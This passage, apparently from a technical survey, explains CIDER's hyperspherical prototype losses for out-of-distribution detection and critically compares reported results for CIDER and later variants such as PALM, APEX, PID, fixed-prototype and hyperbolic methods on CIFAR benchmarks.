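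The probability model should not be taken too literally. The loss maximises the probability of the label given the feature, and nothing in it fits $\kappa$ to the actual scatter of the features. CIDER's default temperature of 0.1 corresponds to $\kappa = 10$. In 128 dimensions, a vMF distribution with that concentration is almost uniform, and a typical sample would be about 85 degrees from its prototype. The test features of a CIDER network on CIFAR-10 are 21.4 degrees from theirs. A standard approximation for the concentration is

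$$\hat\kappa \approx \frac{r\,(d - r^2)}{1 - r^2}$$

where $r$ is the average cosine to the class mean. It puts the real value near 900. The temperature is therefore best understood as an ordinary softmax temperature, as in SupCon, and the vMF model as a motivation for the form of the loss.

### The dispersion loss

The compactness loss already pushes images away from the prototypes of other classes, but this push fades once the classes are easy to tell apart. Suppose a dog image lies exactly on the dog prototype, the cat prototype is 60 degrees away, and the truck prototype is at a right angle to both. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of "dog" is 99.3%. Moving dogs and cats further apart would barely reduce the loss, although a fox image halfway between the two prototypes would be only 30 degrees from each.

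The dispersion loss supplies the missing pressure. It contains only prototypes:

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \log\left(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \ne i} e^{\mu_i^{\top}\mu_j/\tau}\right)$$

For each class, the inner sum is large if any other prototype is close, and the exponential makes the closest ones count most. On CIFAR-100, if one other prototype is 60 degrees away and the remaining 98 are at right angles, the closest one accounts for 60% of the sum.

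A simplex ETF minimises this loss. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so $L_{\text{dis}}$ is at least the average cosine between prototypes divided by $\tau$. That average cosine cannot be lower than $-1/(C-1)$. The loss therefore cannot fall below $-1/((C-1)\tau)$, and it reaches this value only when every pair of prototypes has cosine $-1/(C-1)$, as in a simplex ETF.

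The full objective is a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{CIDER}} = L_{\text{dis}} + \lambda_c\, L_{\text{comp}}$$

Ming and colleagues set $\lambda_c = 2$ so that both terms start at a similar size, and a rough calculation for CIFAR-100 is consistent with this. An untrained network gives nearly the same feature to every image, so all cosines are close to 1 and the dispersion loss starts near 10. The compactness loss starts near $\log 100 = 4.6$, which $\lambda_c$ doubles to 9.2.

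### A loss value with three prototypes

Take the same three prototypes, with a cosine of 0.5 between dog and cat and 0 for the other two pairs. A dog image has cosines of 0.9 to the dog prototype, 0.7 to cat and 0.1 to truck. With $\tau = 0.1$,

$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\log\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9} + e^{7} + e^{1}} = 0.127$$

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{3}\left[\log\frac{e^{5} + e^{0}}{2} + \log\frac{e^{5} + e^{0}}{2} + \log\frac{e^{0} + e^{0}}{2}\right] = \frac{4.31 + 4.31 + 0}{3} = 2.88$$

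and the total is $2.88 + 2 \times 0.127 = 3.13$.

Most of this loss comes from the spacing of the prototypes. Moving the image exactly onto its prototype would lower the total by about 0.24. Turning the cat prototype to a right angle from the dog prototype would lower the dispersion loss by 2.88, to zero. With all three prototypes 120 degrees apart, the dispersion loss would be −5, its minimum for three classes, so a negative loss during training is not a problem.

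### How the prototypes move

Recomputing every class mean after every training step would be slow. CIDER instead keeps a moving average for each class. Whenever an image of class $c$ passes through the network, its feature shifts the prototype slightly:

$$\mu_c \leftarrow \text{Normalize}\big(\alpha\, \mu_c + (1-\alpha)\, z\big)$$

The factor $\alpha$ is 0.95 by default, so each new feature gets a weight of 5%. Training updates the prototypes one image at a time, so each batch changes a prototype more when there are fewer classes. A batch of 512 images gives 1,024 altered copies. On CIFAR-100, that is about ten per class, and the prototype from before the batch keeps roughly 60% of its weight. On CIFAR-10, it is about a hundred per class, and the old prototype keeps less than 1% of its weight.

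The update also carries the gradient of the dispersion loss. That loss depends only on the prototypes, which gradient descent does not change directly, so it can affect the network only through the features just added to the averages. An implementation that treats the updated prototypes as constants will run without errors and report a dispersion loss, but that loss will have no effect on training.

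### The algorithm and its settings

One pass through the training data looks like this:

```
for images, labels in batches(train_set, size=512):
    x, y = two_random_alterations(images, labels)   # 1,024 copies
    z = normalise(head(encoder(x)))                 # 128 numbers each

    for z_i, c in zip(z, y):                        # moving averages
        mu[c] = normalise(0.95 * mu[c] + 0.05 * z_i)

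    L_comp = cross_entropy(z @ mu.T / 0.1, y)       # mean over copies
    L_dis  = mean_i( log( mean_{j != i}( exp(mu[i] @ mu[j] / 0.1) ) ) )
    loss   = L_dis + 2 * L_comp
    update(encoder, head, loss)
```

Ming and colleagues' equation averages the compactness loss over the batch, but their pseudocode sums it. Summing would make the compactness term hundreds of times larger, so a weight of 2 would no longer balance it against the dispersion loss.

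Training runs for 500 epochs using stochastic gradient descent with momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate that starts at 0.5 and declines along a cosine curve. The encoder is a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100. The projection head is a single linear layer for CIFAR-10 and two layers with a nonlinearity for CIFAR-100. Ming and colleagues took most of these values from Sehwag and colleagues' SupCon recipe without tuning them. A linear classifier trained afterwards on the encoder's features predicts the known classes, and the nearest-neighbour (KNN) score detects unfamiliar inputs.

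### Results on CIFAR-100

The main experiment compared CIDER with SSD+ and KNN+, which both use SupCon training. KNN+ uses the same score as CIDER, so comparing KNN+ with CIDER isolates the effect of the training loss. Average FPR95 over five OOD sets was 67.16% for SSD+, 60.22% for KNN+ and 46.89% for CIDER.

CIDER averaged 46.5% over three training runs, with a spread of 2.0 points. The table gives FPR95 for each OOD set, with CIDER's results averaged over the three runs. LSUN and iSUN are collections of scene photographs.

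| OOD set | SSD+ | KNN+ | CIDER, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 31.2 | 39.2 | 23.7 ± 2.3 |
| Places365 | 77.7 | 80.7 | 79.4 ± 1.8 |
| LSUN | 79.4 | 49.0 | 22.0 ± 5.1 |
| iSUN | 80.9 | 75.0 | 62.2 ± 8.5 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 57.2 | 45.0 ± 6.0 |
| Average | 67.2 | 60.2 | 46.5 ± 2.0 |

CIDER reduced false acceptances on four of the five sets, including by 27 points on LSUN, but made almost no difference on Places365. The improvement looks much smaller in AUROC, which rose from 86.1% for KNN+ to 87.7% for CIDER. On Places365, AUROC fell from 77.6% to an average of 73.0% over the three CIDER runs. CIDER's gains were therefore mostly at the strict threshold that FPR95 uses. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed, at 75.4% for CIDER, 75.1% for SupCon and 74.6% for cross-entropy.

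Ming and colleagues report a gain over KNN+ of 13.33 points in their conference abstract, but gave 19.36 in an earlier one. The KNN+ result is the same in both versions, but CIDER's average FPR95 was 40.85% in the earlier one. The smaller figure is safer to quote because it is based on an average over three runs. Zou and colleagues, using the same networks and OOD sets, also find a difference of 13.3 points, with 48.9% for CIDER and 62.2% for KNN+. Winkens and colleagues' combination of cross-entropy with an unsupervised contrastive loss did slightly better than KNN+, the most recent rival, with an average FPR95 of 59.6%.

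KNN+ and SSD+ left little room for improvement on CIFAR-10. CIDER's average FPR95 was 12.95%, compared with 13.66% for KNN+ and 14.56% for SSD+, and three runs of CIDER varied by 1.3 points. CIDER did slightly worse than KNN+ on SVHN, Places365 and Textures.

All of these OOD sets come from other collections of photographs. An earlier version of the paper also tested the two CIFAR datasets against each other, scoring every method with the Mahalanobis distance. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, AUROC was 75.1% for cross-entropy, 91.7% for SSD+ and 93.0% for CIDER. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, it was 62.8%, 75.7% and 77.0%. The improvements over cross-entropy are large partly because the Mahalanobis distance makes that baseline weak. With plain MSP, Sehwag and colleagues' cross-entropy ResNet-50 reached 78.0% when CIFAR-100 was the known dataset, slightly more than CIDER. One later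 retest by other researchers, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026), included a prototype loss and also found cross-entropy best on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100.

### Compactness, dispersion and separability in degrees

Ming and colleagues measured whether the losses had the intended effect on the geometry. They computed dispersion and compactness as average cosines:

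$$\text{Dispersion} = \frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \mu_i^{\top}\mu_j, \qquad \text{Compactness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^{\top}\mu_{c(i)}$$

They then converted both to degrees, so a smaller compactness means tighter classes. A third measure, separability, compares unfamiliar images with known ones. For each image, take the angle $\theta(x)$ to the nearest prototype, whichever class that is. Separability is the average for OOD images minus the average for known images:

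$$\text{Separability} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{OOD}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{OOD}}} \theta(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{ID}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{ID}}} \theta(x)$$

These are the results for the CIFAR-10 test set. The last two columns give separability, first from CIFAR-100 alone and then as an average over CIFAR-100, LSUN, iSUN, Textures and SVHN:

| Training loss | Dispersion | Compactness | Separability, CIFAR-100 | Separability, average |
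|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 7.1° | 12.0° |
| SupCon | 75.5° | 22.1° | 23.9° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 31.4° | 42.5° |

(The paper's introduction describes the 29.9 degrees as the average angle between known and unfamiliar data. By its own definition, it is a difference between two such angles.)

Compactness barely differs between the three losses. CIDER's compactness loss made test images cluster only 0.7 degrees more tightly than SupCon did, and cross-entropy was within about 3 degrees. The spacing between classes changed more, widening by 20 degrees compared with cross-entropy. It was still almost 9 degrees short of a simplex ETF, even though that arrangement minimises the dispersion loss. Zou and colleagues argue that CIDER cannot guarantee the widest possible spacing, so they fix the prototypes before training.

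These angles can also be used to check the assumption that unfamiliar images land between the known classes. With prototypes 87.5 degrees apart, the midpoint of two classes is about 44 degrees from each. Known images are about 21 degrees from the nearest prototype, and OOD images average 42.5 degrees more, or roughly 64 degrees. Even CIFAR-100 images average about 53. The typical unfamiliar image is therefore well beyond the midpoint distance from its nearest prototype, and lies somewhere among several prototypes or partly in directions that the prototypes don't span. Many unfamiliar images may still lie midway between two classes, and those would be among the hardest to detect.

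Separability is also a poor predictor of detection here. It rose by 42% from SupCon to CIDER, but average FPR95 on the same dataset improved by only 0.7 points over KNN+. The average gap between two groups can widen a lot because the easy cases move further away, even if there is little change in where the groups overlap, which is what FPR95 depends on. The 13-point gain came on CIFAR-100, where this table gives no angles, so the experiments do not directly connect the wider spacing to the better detection.

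### Training with only one of the losses

The ablation comes closer to testing that connection. Ming and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 networks with the dispersion loss alone, the compactness loss alone, and both. With dispersion alone, accuracy was about 2% and detection was near chance, because spreading the class averages apart does not require the images of a class to be near their average. Compactness alone gave roughly the same accuracy as SupCon.

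The comparison that matters is between compactness alone and both losses. Here are the AUROCs:

| OOD set | Compactness only | Both losses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 79.63 | 73.43 | −6.20 |
| iSUN | 84.45 | 82.98 | −1.47 |
| Average over all five sets | 85.67 | 87.67 | +2.00 |

For the average to rise by 2 points despite these losses, the other three sets (SVHN, LSUN and Textures) must have gained about 5.9 points each. Compactness alone, at 85.7%, was no better than KNN+ at 86.1%, so whatever advantage CIDER has over SupCon in average AUROC comes from the dispersion loss. But the compactness loss without any explicit dispersion already provided nearly all of the final performance, and adding dispersion lowered AUROC on two of the five test sets. These results support a weaker claim than Ming and colleagues' conclusion that dispersion is the key to OOD detection.

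Chance could explain part of this. Over three runs, CIDER's average AUROC varied by 1.0 point and its AUROC on Places365 by 3.9, so the average gain is about twice the variation between runs and the loss on Places365 is about one and a half times. In the earlier version of the paper, the same ablation instead showed gains on all five sets, with an average of 4.6 points but only 0.3 on Places365.

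The trouble with Places365 may arise because its photographs of places overlap with CIFAR-100 classes such as forest, mountain, sea, road, house and bridge. Many of the images closely resemble a known class, and some arguably belong to one, so wider spacing would not help to detect them. SVHN and Textures, which did better with dispersion, look much less like the training classes. LSUN fits this explanation less well, since it also contains scenes.

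CIDER also did much better than ProxyAnchor, an image-retrieval loss that learns one prototype per class but doesn't explicitly push prototypes apart. ProxyAnchor's average FPR95 was 66.0% on CIFAR-100 and 34.0% on CIFAR-10. Ming and colleagues attribute the difference to dispersion. But ProxyAnchor also starts from random prototypes and learns them by gradient descent, and its loss has a different form, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the ablation.

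### Choosing the settings

Ming and colleagues varied one setting at a time on CIFAR-100:

| Setting | Default | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature $\tau$ | 0.1 | Small values detect better |
| Compactness weight $\lambda_c$ | 2 | Little change from 0.5 to 2, best near 1 |
| Update factor $\alpha$ | 0.95 | Good over a wide range, best at 0.5 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.5 | Good at 0.4 to 0.5, worse at 0.1 |
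| Batch size | 512 | Better than SupCon at every size tested |

These are useful as safe ranges but not as exact optima. The experiments measured performance on the same five OOD sets as the main results, and an engineer choosing settings has no such data. The absolute values also don't match the main experiment. In the earlier version, the best FPR95 for any compactness weight is 50.75%, but the main table lists 40.85% with the default weight of 2.

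The result for $\alpha$ is surprising because one would expect a value of 0.5 to make the prototypes too noisy. At that value, the most recent image of a class has half the weight in its prototype, and the ten most recent have almost all of it. A possible but untested explanation is that the dispersion loss acts on the network only through the newest features, and a lower $\alpha$ gives those features more weight.

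CIDER tolerates small batches because it compares each image with a prototype that persists from earlier batches, whereas SupCon needs other images of the same class in the batch. On CIFAR-10, a DenseNet-101 trained with a batch size of 128 had an average FPR95 of 10.0% with CIDER and 22.2% with SSD+, both using the Mahalanobis distance. With ResNet-18 and a batch size of 512, the two methods were within a few points of each other. Some of the larger gap with DenseNet-101 may come from the architecture rather than the batch size.

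CIDER's losses can also supplement SupCon when batches contain too few images of each class. In tests from an earlier version of the paper, adding them to SupCon lowered FPR95 at every batch size tested, although CIDER alone did better at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024.

The losses also work alongside cross-entropy, which avoids a second stage of training for the classifier. On CIFAR-100, the combination had an average AUROC of 86.3% and an accuracy of 74.4%. Ming and colleagues compare this with 75.3% AUROC and 74.6% accuracy for cross-entropy alone, but that AUROC is for MSP. The same network reached 82.6% with the energy score, so the added losses probably improve AUROC by nearer 4 points than 11. CIDER without cross-entropy reached 88.1% in that version.

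### Fine-tuning on ImageNet-100

Training from scratch for 500 epochs takes a lot of compute on large images, so many engineers start from a pretrained network instead. Ming and colleagues tested CIDER in this setting with a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. They froze its first three residual blocks and fine-tuned the last block and a nonlinear projection head for ten epochs on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 classes. They trained one copy with the CIDER loss and another with the SupCon loss, and used the KNN score for both. CIDER detected unfamiliar images better than SupCon on every OOD set.

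Training part of the network for ten epochs was enough for the loss to make a difference, which is encouraging for anyone who can't run the full schedule. However, the network had been pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its features represented far more than the 100 classes treated as known. This helped both losses equally, but a network trained only on the known classes would lack this advantage.

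## Several prototypes per class, fixed prototypes and other variants

CIDER gives each class one prototype, updates the prototypes during training, and has no loss for the space between classes. Later methods change one or more of these choices, and some replace the sphere with another space.

Most papers on these variants use the same test: CIFAR-100 as the known classes, a ResNet-34 trained for 500 epochs, and the five OOD sets from Ming and colleagues' experiments. Even so, CIDER's average FPR95 on this test is 40.9%, 46.5%, 47.0% or 48.9%, depending on the paper. A gain of a few points over CIDER is therefore meaningful only if CIDER's result comes from the same study.

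### A mixture of prototypes for each class

Suppose the features of dog photographs form two groups, faces and whole animals, with centres 60 degrees apart. A single dog prototype would sit midway between them, and CIDER's compactness loss would pull both groups towards a region that had contained no dog features. With two prototypes, each group could tighten around its own centre.

Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced PALM, which gives every class $K = 6$ prototypes. Its main loss is CIDER's compactness loss with a weighted sum over prototypes in place of each single term:

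$$A_c(z_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}^{c}\, e^{z_i^{\top}\mu_k^{c}/\tau}, \qquad L_{\text{mix}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{A_{c(i)}(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} A_j(z_i)}$$

The weight $w_{i,k}^{c}$ is the degree to which image $i$ belongs to prototype $k$ of class $c$. PALM computes the weights afresh for each batch:

1. For each class, make a table of $e^{z_i^{\top}\mu_k/\epsilon}$ with one row per prototype and one column per image, using $\epsilon = 0.05$.
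2. Rescale the rows so that every prototype has the same total weight, then the columns so that every image does. Repeat this three times (the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm).
3. For each image, keep the five largest weights and set the sixth to zero.

Without the second step, all dogs might end up with the same prototype. But equal totals also force a class with only one natural group to use all six prototypes equally. (The procedure assigns images only to prototypes of their own class, so it does not define the weights for other classes in the denominator.)

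The prototypes move by a weighted version of CIDER's moving average:

$$\mu_k^c \leftarrow \text{Normalize}\Big(\alpha\,\mu_k^c + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i:\,c(i)=c} w_{i,k}^c\, z_i\Big)$$

Lu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.999 and found that high values worked best, whereas CIDER did best at 0.5. They attribute this to slow-moving prototypes keeping the assignments consistent. If a prototype moved sharply between batches, its images would keep changing groups, which cannot happen with one prototype per class.

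A second loss pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. It is useful but not essential. Adding it lowered average FPR95 from 33.8% to 28.0%.

Lu and colleagues compare that 28.0% with 40.9% for CIDER, but they scored PALM with the Mahalanobis distance and CIDER with KNN. PALM reached 30.2% with KNN, so the choice of score accounts for only about 2 of the 13 points. Both methods used the same backbone and number of epochs, but PALM used a weight decay of $10^{-6}$ and CIDER one of $10^{-4}$. Over three runs, PALM averaged 31.3%, with a spread of 3.9 points, and CIDER averaged 46.5%. PALM had a lower FPR95 than CIDER on all five OOD sets, including Places365, where it reached 65.5% compared with CIDER's 79.4%.

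Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025) found a much smaller AUROC gap between PALM and CIDER than the 5.4 points that Lu and colleagues report over three runs. In *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, they scored the published CIFAR-100 models of both methods with KNN on the OpenOOD test sets. AUROC was 86.2% for CIDER and 87.8% for PALM, and on the near-OOD sets it was 75.4% and 79.0%.

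PALM's own paper also reports cases where it does worse than other methods. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, its average FPR95 was 15.0%, slightly worse than CIDER's 13.0%. With CIFAR-100 as the known dataset and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, its AUROC was 72.3%, compared with 76.3% for MSP on a cross-entropy network. Modelling several groups within a class does not help much if the unfamiliar image resembles one of those groups.

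Since PALM finds the groups itself, it can also train without labels, using one pool of prototypes for the whole dataset. On CIFAR-100 this version had an average FPR95 of 43.4%, compared with 53.6% for CSI. CIDER, which trains with labels, did only slightly better, at 40.9%.

### Choosing the number of prototypes

Using six prototypes for every class may be too many for apples and too few for dogs. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked whether this causes problems in a PALM network trained on CIFAR-100. Of its 600 prototypes, 55 nearly coincided with a prototype of another class (cosine similarity above 0.99). The pairs included leopard and tiger, rose and tulip, and bus and train.

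Their method, APEX, chooses a number for each class once, before training. It takes features of the training images from DINOv2, a large network pretrained on other images, and fits mixtures of Gaussians with different numbers of components to each class. It then picks the number that minimises the Bayesian information criterion:

$$K_c = \arg\min_{k}\,\big[N(k)\,\ln n_c - 2\ln \hat L_c(k)\big]$$

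Here $N(k)$ is the number of parameters in a mixture of $k$ components, $n_c$ the number of images in the class and $\hat L_c(k)$ the likelihood of the best fit. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so each extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by at least 3.1 to be worth including. Training then proceeds much as in PALM.

APEX also changes the score. It divides the Mahalanobis distance to each class by a measure of how good that class's prototypes are:

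$$S(h) = \min_c \frac{(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)}{1 + \alpha\,\text{Conf}(c)}, \qquad \text{Conf}(c) = \tau_q \log \sum_{k=1}^{K_c} e^{Q_k/\tau_q}$$

A low score means the input is familiar. The quality $Q_k$ is higher when a prototype is close to its own images and far from other classes' prototypes. But the sum also grows with the number of prototypes. If a class has $K_c$ prototypes, all with quality $Q$, its confidence is $Q + \tau_q \log K_c$. A class with more prototypes therefore accepts inputs from further away, even if its prototypes are no better.

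*How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* changes the number during training instead. Its method, PID, measures the variance $v_k$ of the features assigned to each prototype and splits the prototype in two, along the direction of greatest variation, when

$$v_k > \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K_c}\sum_{j=1}^{K_c} v_j, \qquad \lambda = 2$$

This rule detects uneven variance among a class's prototypes, not how varied the class is overall. If all the prototypes have equally high variance, none of them splits. A class with one or two prototypes can never gain another, because neither of two variances can exceed their sum.

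PID removes a prototype when the following ratio is below 2.5:

$$B_k = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest prototype of another class}}{\text{distance to the nearest prototype of the same class}}$$

where distance means one minus the cosine. In the example of dog faces and whole dogs, the two prototypes are 60 degrees apart, a distance of 0.5. If the nearest cat prototype is at a right angle to both, at a distance of 1, the ratio is 2 and the rule marks both dog prototypes for removal. It can therefore discard the distinct subgroups that extra prototypes should represent.

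In the experiment, the total number of prototypes rose to 726 by epoch 250 and fell to 168 by epoch 300. The final count averages fewer than two per class, which is closer to CIDER than to PALM.

Both 2026 papers use a ResNet-34, 500 epochs and Mahalanobis-based scores, and both list the same result for PALM, which is worse than PALM's own paper reports:

| Method on CIFAR-100 | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
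|---|---|---|
| PALM, main result in its own paper | 28.0 | 93.8 |
| PALM, three runs in its own paper | 31.3 ± 3.9 | 93.0 ± 1.1 |
| PALM, as listed in the 2026 papers | 33.4 | 92.5 |
| APEX, adapted numbers only | 30.1 ± 1.3 | 92.6 ± 0.6 |
| APEX, with its new score | 29.3 ± 1.4 | 92.9 ± 0.5 |
| PID | 25.3 ± 1.4 | 93.9 ± 0.5 |

APEX's result is well within the range of PALM's own runs. An ablation also casts doubt on the explanation for its improvement. When Peng and colleagues shuffled the prototype counts among the classes, FPR95 was 30.8%, only 0.7 points worse than with the original assignment. They conclude that matching the count to the class is central to the method, but about four fifths of the improvement over PALM remained after shuffling. They also report that APEX eliminated near-coincident prototypes, though its closest pair was about 9.2 degrees apart, just above the 8.1-degree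 cut-off for a collision.

PID has the best average, but only at $\lambda = 2.0$. Raising $\lambda$ to 2.1 increased FPR95 from 25.3% to 38.6%, and lowering it to 1.9 increased FPR95 to 36.7%. At all five other values tested, PID was no better than the listed PALM result. An engineer without examples of the unfamiliar inputs would have no way to find this value. On CIFAR-10 images, PID's AUROC was 67.7%, lower than PALM's and almost 9 points below MSP's.

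### Fixing the prototypes before training

CIDER tries to spread the prototypes and train the network at the same time, and the two goals can interfere. On CIFAR-10, its prototypes ended up almost 9 degrees short of the widest possible spacing. Zou and colleagues separate the steps. They start from the class averages of the network's features and spread them by gradient descent on

$$L_{\text{spread}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log\left(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne i} e^{\left(\mu_i^{\top}\mu_j + \frac{1}{C-1}\right)^2/\tau}\right)$$

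The loss is zero when every pair of prototypes has the cosine of a simplex ETF, $-1/(C-1)$, and it penalises pairs that are too far apart or too close. The prototypes then stay fixed, and the network trains on CIDER's compactness loss alone.

Zou and colleagues compare the spreading step to minimising a quadratic function, but this does not guarantee that the step finds the best arrangement of prototypes. The exponent is quadratic in the cosines, which are themselves products of the prototypes being optimised. CIFAR-100 doesn't need the guarantee, because a 128-dimensional head has room for a simplex ETF of 100 classes, which can be computed from a formula without optimisation.

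This is the cleanest comparison with CIDER among these variants, because both methods use the same backbone, epochs, batch size, learning rate and scoring methods. With KNN, average FPR95 fell from 48.9% to 43.5%, more than twice the spread that Ming and colleagues found between CIDER runs. AUROC rose only from 87.4% to 87.8%, which is within that spread. With the Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 fell from 49.4% to 44.6% and AUROC rose from 88.0% to 89.0%. Fixing the prototypes seems to help modestly, mainly by lowering FPR95.

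It also saves time, but it is unclear how much. Zou and colleagues measured 131 seconds per epoch for CIDER and 50 for both their method and SupCon. Lu and colleagues measured 24 seconds for CIDER and 19 for SupCon. CIDER updates its prototypes one image at a time, so its speed probably depends heavily on how the code handles that loop.

Mettes, van der Pol and Snoek proposed fixing prototypes in advance for classification and regression in *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks* (2019), before the idea was used for detection. They spread the prototypes apart by reducing each one's largest cosine similarity to any other. They then trained the network with the loss $(1 - z^{\top}\mu)^2$, which only pulls each image toward the prototype of its own class. Zou and colleagues' softmax loss also pushes the image away from the prototypes of other classes.

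### Learning the class centres

The opposite approach is to let gradient descent move the class centres freely, like the weights of an ordinary classification layer. Feng, Jin and Wang argue in *CASE* that fixed centres cannot adapt to similarities between classes, and that batch averages are unreliable when a batch contains few images of a class.

They describe CASE as a method based on Euclidean distance, but it normalises both the features and the centres first, so it never leaves the sphere. Its compactness loss applies a softmax to $-\lVert z - \mu_c \rVert^2 / s$, where the network predicts a scale $s$ between 0 and 1 for each image. Since the squared distance equals $2 - 2z^{\top}\mu_c$, this gives the same probabilities as cosines with a temperature of $s/2$. The real novelties are the learned centres and a separate temperature for each image. A second loss pushes the centres apart.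 (Its printed formula averages $e^{\lVert \mu_j - \mu_k\rVert^2}$, which would draw them together when minimised, so the exponent presumably needs a minus sign.)

CASE's results are not comparable with CIDER's, and its tables do not include CIDER. The backbones are the same, but CASE's tests use nine OOD sets and a different score, ODIN, which raises the softmax temperature and slightly alters each image to increase its top probability. CASE's cross-entropy baseline is also weak, with 69.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, about 5 points below Ming and colleagues' cross-entropy network. The reported reduction in FPR95 from 77.2% to 47.3% therefore probably overstates CASE's benefit.

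One of the two more useful comparisons in the paper is with CESED, an earlier method from the same group that uses fixed, evenly spaced centres. With ODIN on CIFAR-100, CASE, which learns its centres, had an average FPR95 5.1 points lower than CESED in one table and 12.3 points lower in another. The gap varies because the two tables give different results for CESED. The apparent conflict with Zou and colleagues' findings may arise because they compared fixed prototypes with moving averages, and because CASE also differs from CESED in its losses.

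The second comparison isolates the effect of the loss that spreads the centres. Adding it to the compactness loss lowered FPR95 from 52.6% to 47.3% and raised AUROC from 87.7% to 88.7%. Averages over five runs varied by only 0.9 points for FPR95 and 0.1 for AUROC. CIDER's own ablation was too noisy to show whether explicit dispersion helps. This comparison is better evidence that it does, though the benefit is small.

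### Training on artificial outliers

None of these losses acts on points between the clusters. NPOS, from *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023), creates artificial outliers there and trains the network to distinguish them from real features. To find the edges of the clusters, it selects training features that are far from their $k$-th nearest neighbour, using the same distance as the KNN score. It then samples random points around those features and keeps the points furthest from the training data.

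Lu and colleagues report results for NPOS and CIDER with the same backbones and the KNN score. On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 was 32.0% for NPOS and 40.9% for CIDER, while AUROC was almost the same, at 89.8% and 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, NPOS had a lower FPR95 than CIDER (9.6% versus 13.0%) but also a lower AUROC (95.2% versus 97.3%). Training on points near the cluster edges might well improve decisions near the threshold without improving the overall ranking.

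PALM uses no artificial outliers, but it did slightly better than NPOS on CIFAR-100, with an FPR95 of 30.2% using KNN. The exception was Textures, where PALM had an FPR95 of 37.0% and NPOS 24.9%. Artificial outliers lie in regions of feature space that are already empty, so they cannot represent a novel input whose features fall within a known class, such as a fox among the dogs. The other methods share this limit.

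### Hyperbolic space and class hierarchies

Every point on a sphere has a direction and nothing else, so there is no natural place for an input that resembles none of the classes. Kasarla and colleagues use the Poincaré ball, the inside of a unit sphere with a distance that grows rapidly towards the edge:

$$d(x, y) = \cosh^{-1}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert x - y\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert x\rVert^2)(1-\lVert y\rVert^2)}\right)$$

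Known classes lie near the edge, and an unrelated input can land near the centre, about equally far from all of them. Feature length is therefore useful again for detecting novel inputs, as it was for the detectors that used it before normalisation.

The method places its prototypes before training, using a hierarchy of the classes. CIFAR-100 comes with a hierarchy that groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses. For example, fox, raccoon and skunk all belong to the superclass "medium-sized mammals". One loss makes the distance between two prototypes match the number of steps between them in the hierarchy. A second loss keeps prototypes at the same level equally far from the centre.

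The second loss matters because the softmax is sensitive to small differences in distance. If two classes have prototypes 0.8 and 0.9 of the way from the centre to the edge, their hyperbolic distances from the centre are 2.20 and 2.94. The method multiplies distances by 10 before the softmax, so an input at the centre would get a probability of 99.9% for the first class. If both prototypes were at 0.9, it would get 50% for each.

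After placing the prototypes, the method fixes them and trains the network with cross-entropy on the negative distances. Kasarla and colleagues compared this with ordinary cross-entropy on 13 OOD detection scores, training a ResNet-34 for 200 epochs in both cases. On CIFAR-100, average AUROC rose for 11 of the 13 scores. It went from 77.1% to 82.4% with MSP and from 83.3% to 85.5% with KNN. On near-OOD sets, five scores did worse, and the best AUROC, 79.1%, came from a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

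They also compared their method with CIDER and PALM, using KNN for all three:

| Method on CIFAR-100 | AUROC | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 86.2 | 75.4 |
| PALM | 87.8 | 79.0 |
| Hyperbolic prototypes | 89.5 | 78.5 |

The models in this comparison use the same type of network and score but were trained differently. The CIDER and PALM models are the published ones, while the hyperbolic network has its own training recipe and uses the class hierarchy as extra information. It also has a 128-dimensional projection head, added for this test. Its KNN result was 85.5% with the original 64-dimensional output and 89.5% with the new head, so the change of head may matter more than the use of hyperbolic space.

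The hierarchy seems most useful when the unknown classes belong to it. Kasarla and colleagues trained on half of the CIFAR-100 classes, with a hierarchy of only those classes, and tested on the other half. AUROC on the held-out classes rose from 77.8% with ordinary training to 82.6%. The hyperbolic network also assigned unknown images to classes closer to the true class in the full hierarchy, so it should be more likely to label a fox "raccoon" than "bus". The nearest common ancestor of the assigned and true classes had an average height of 2.3, compared with 3.3 for ordinary training.

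### Time series and object detection

Prototypes on a sphere can be used for more than images of single objects. SIREN (2022) applied the von Mises-Fisher model, with one prototype per class, to networks that locate and label several objects in a picture. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) applied the same model to signals such as heart recordings, audio and motion data.

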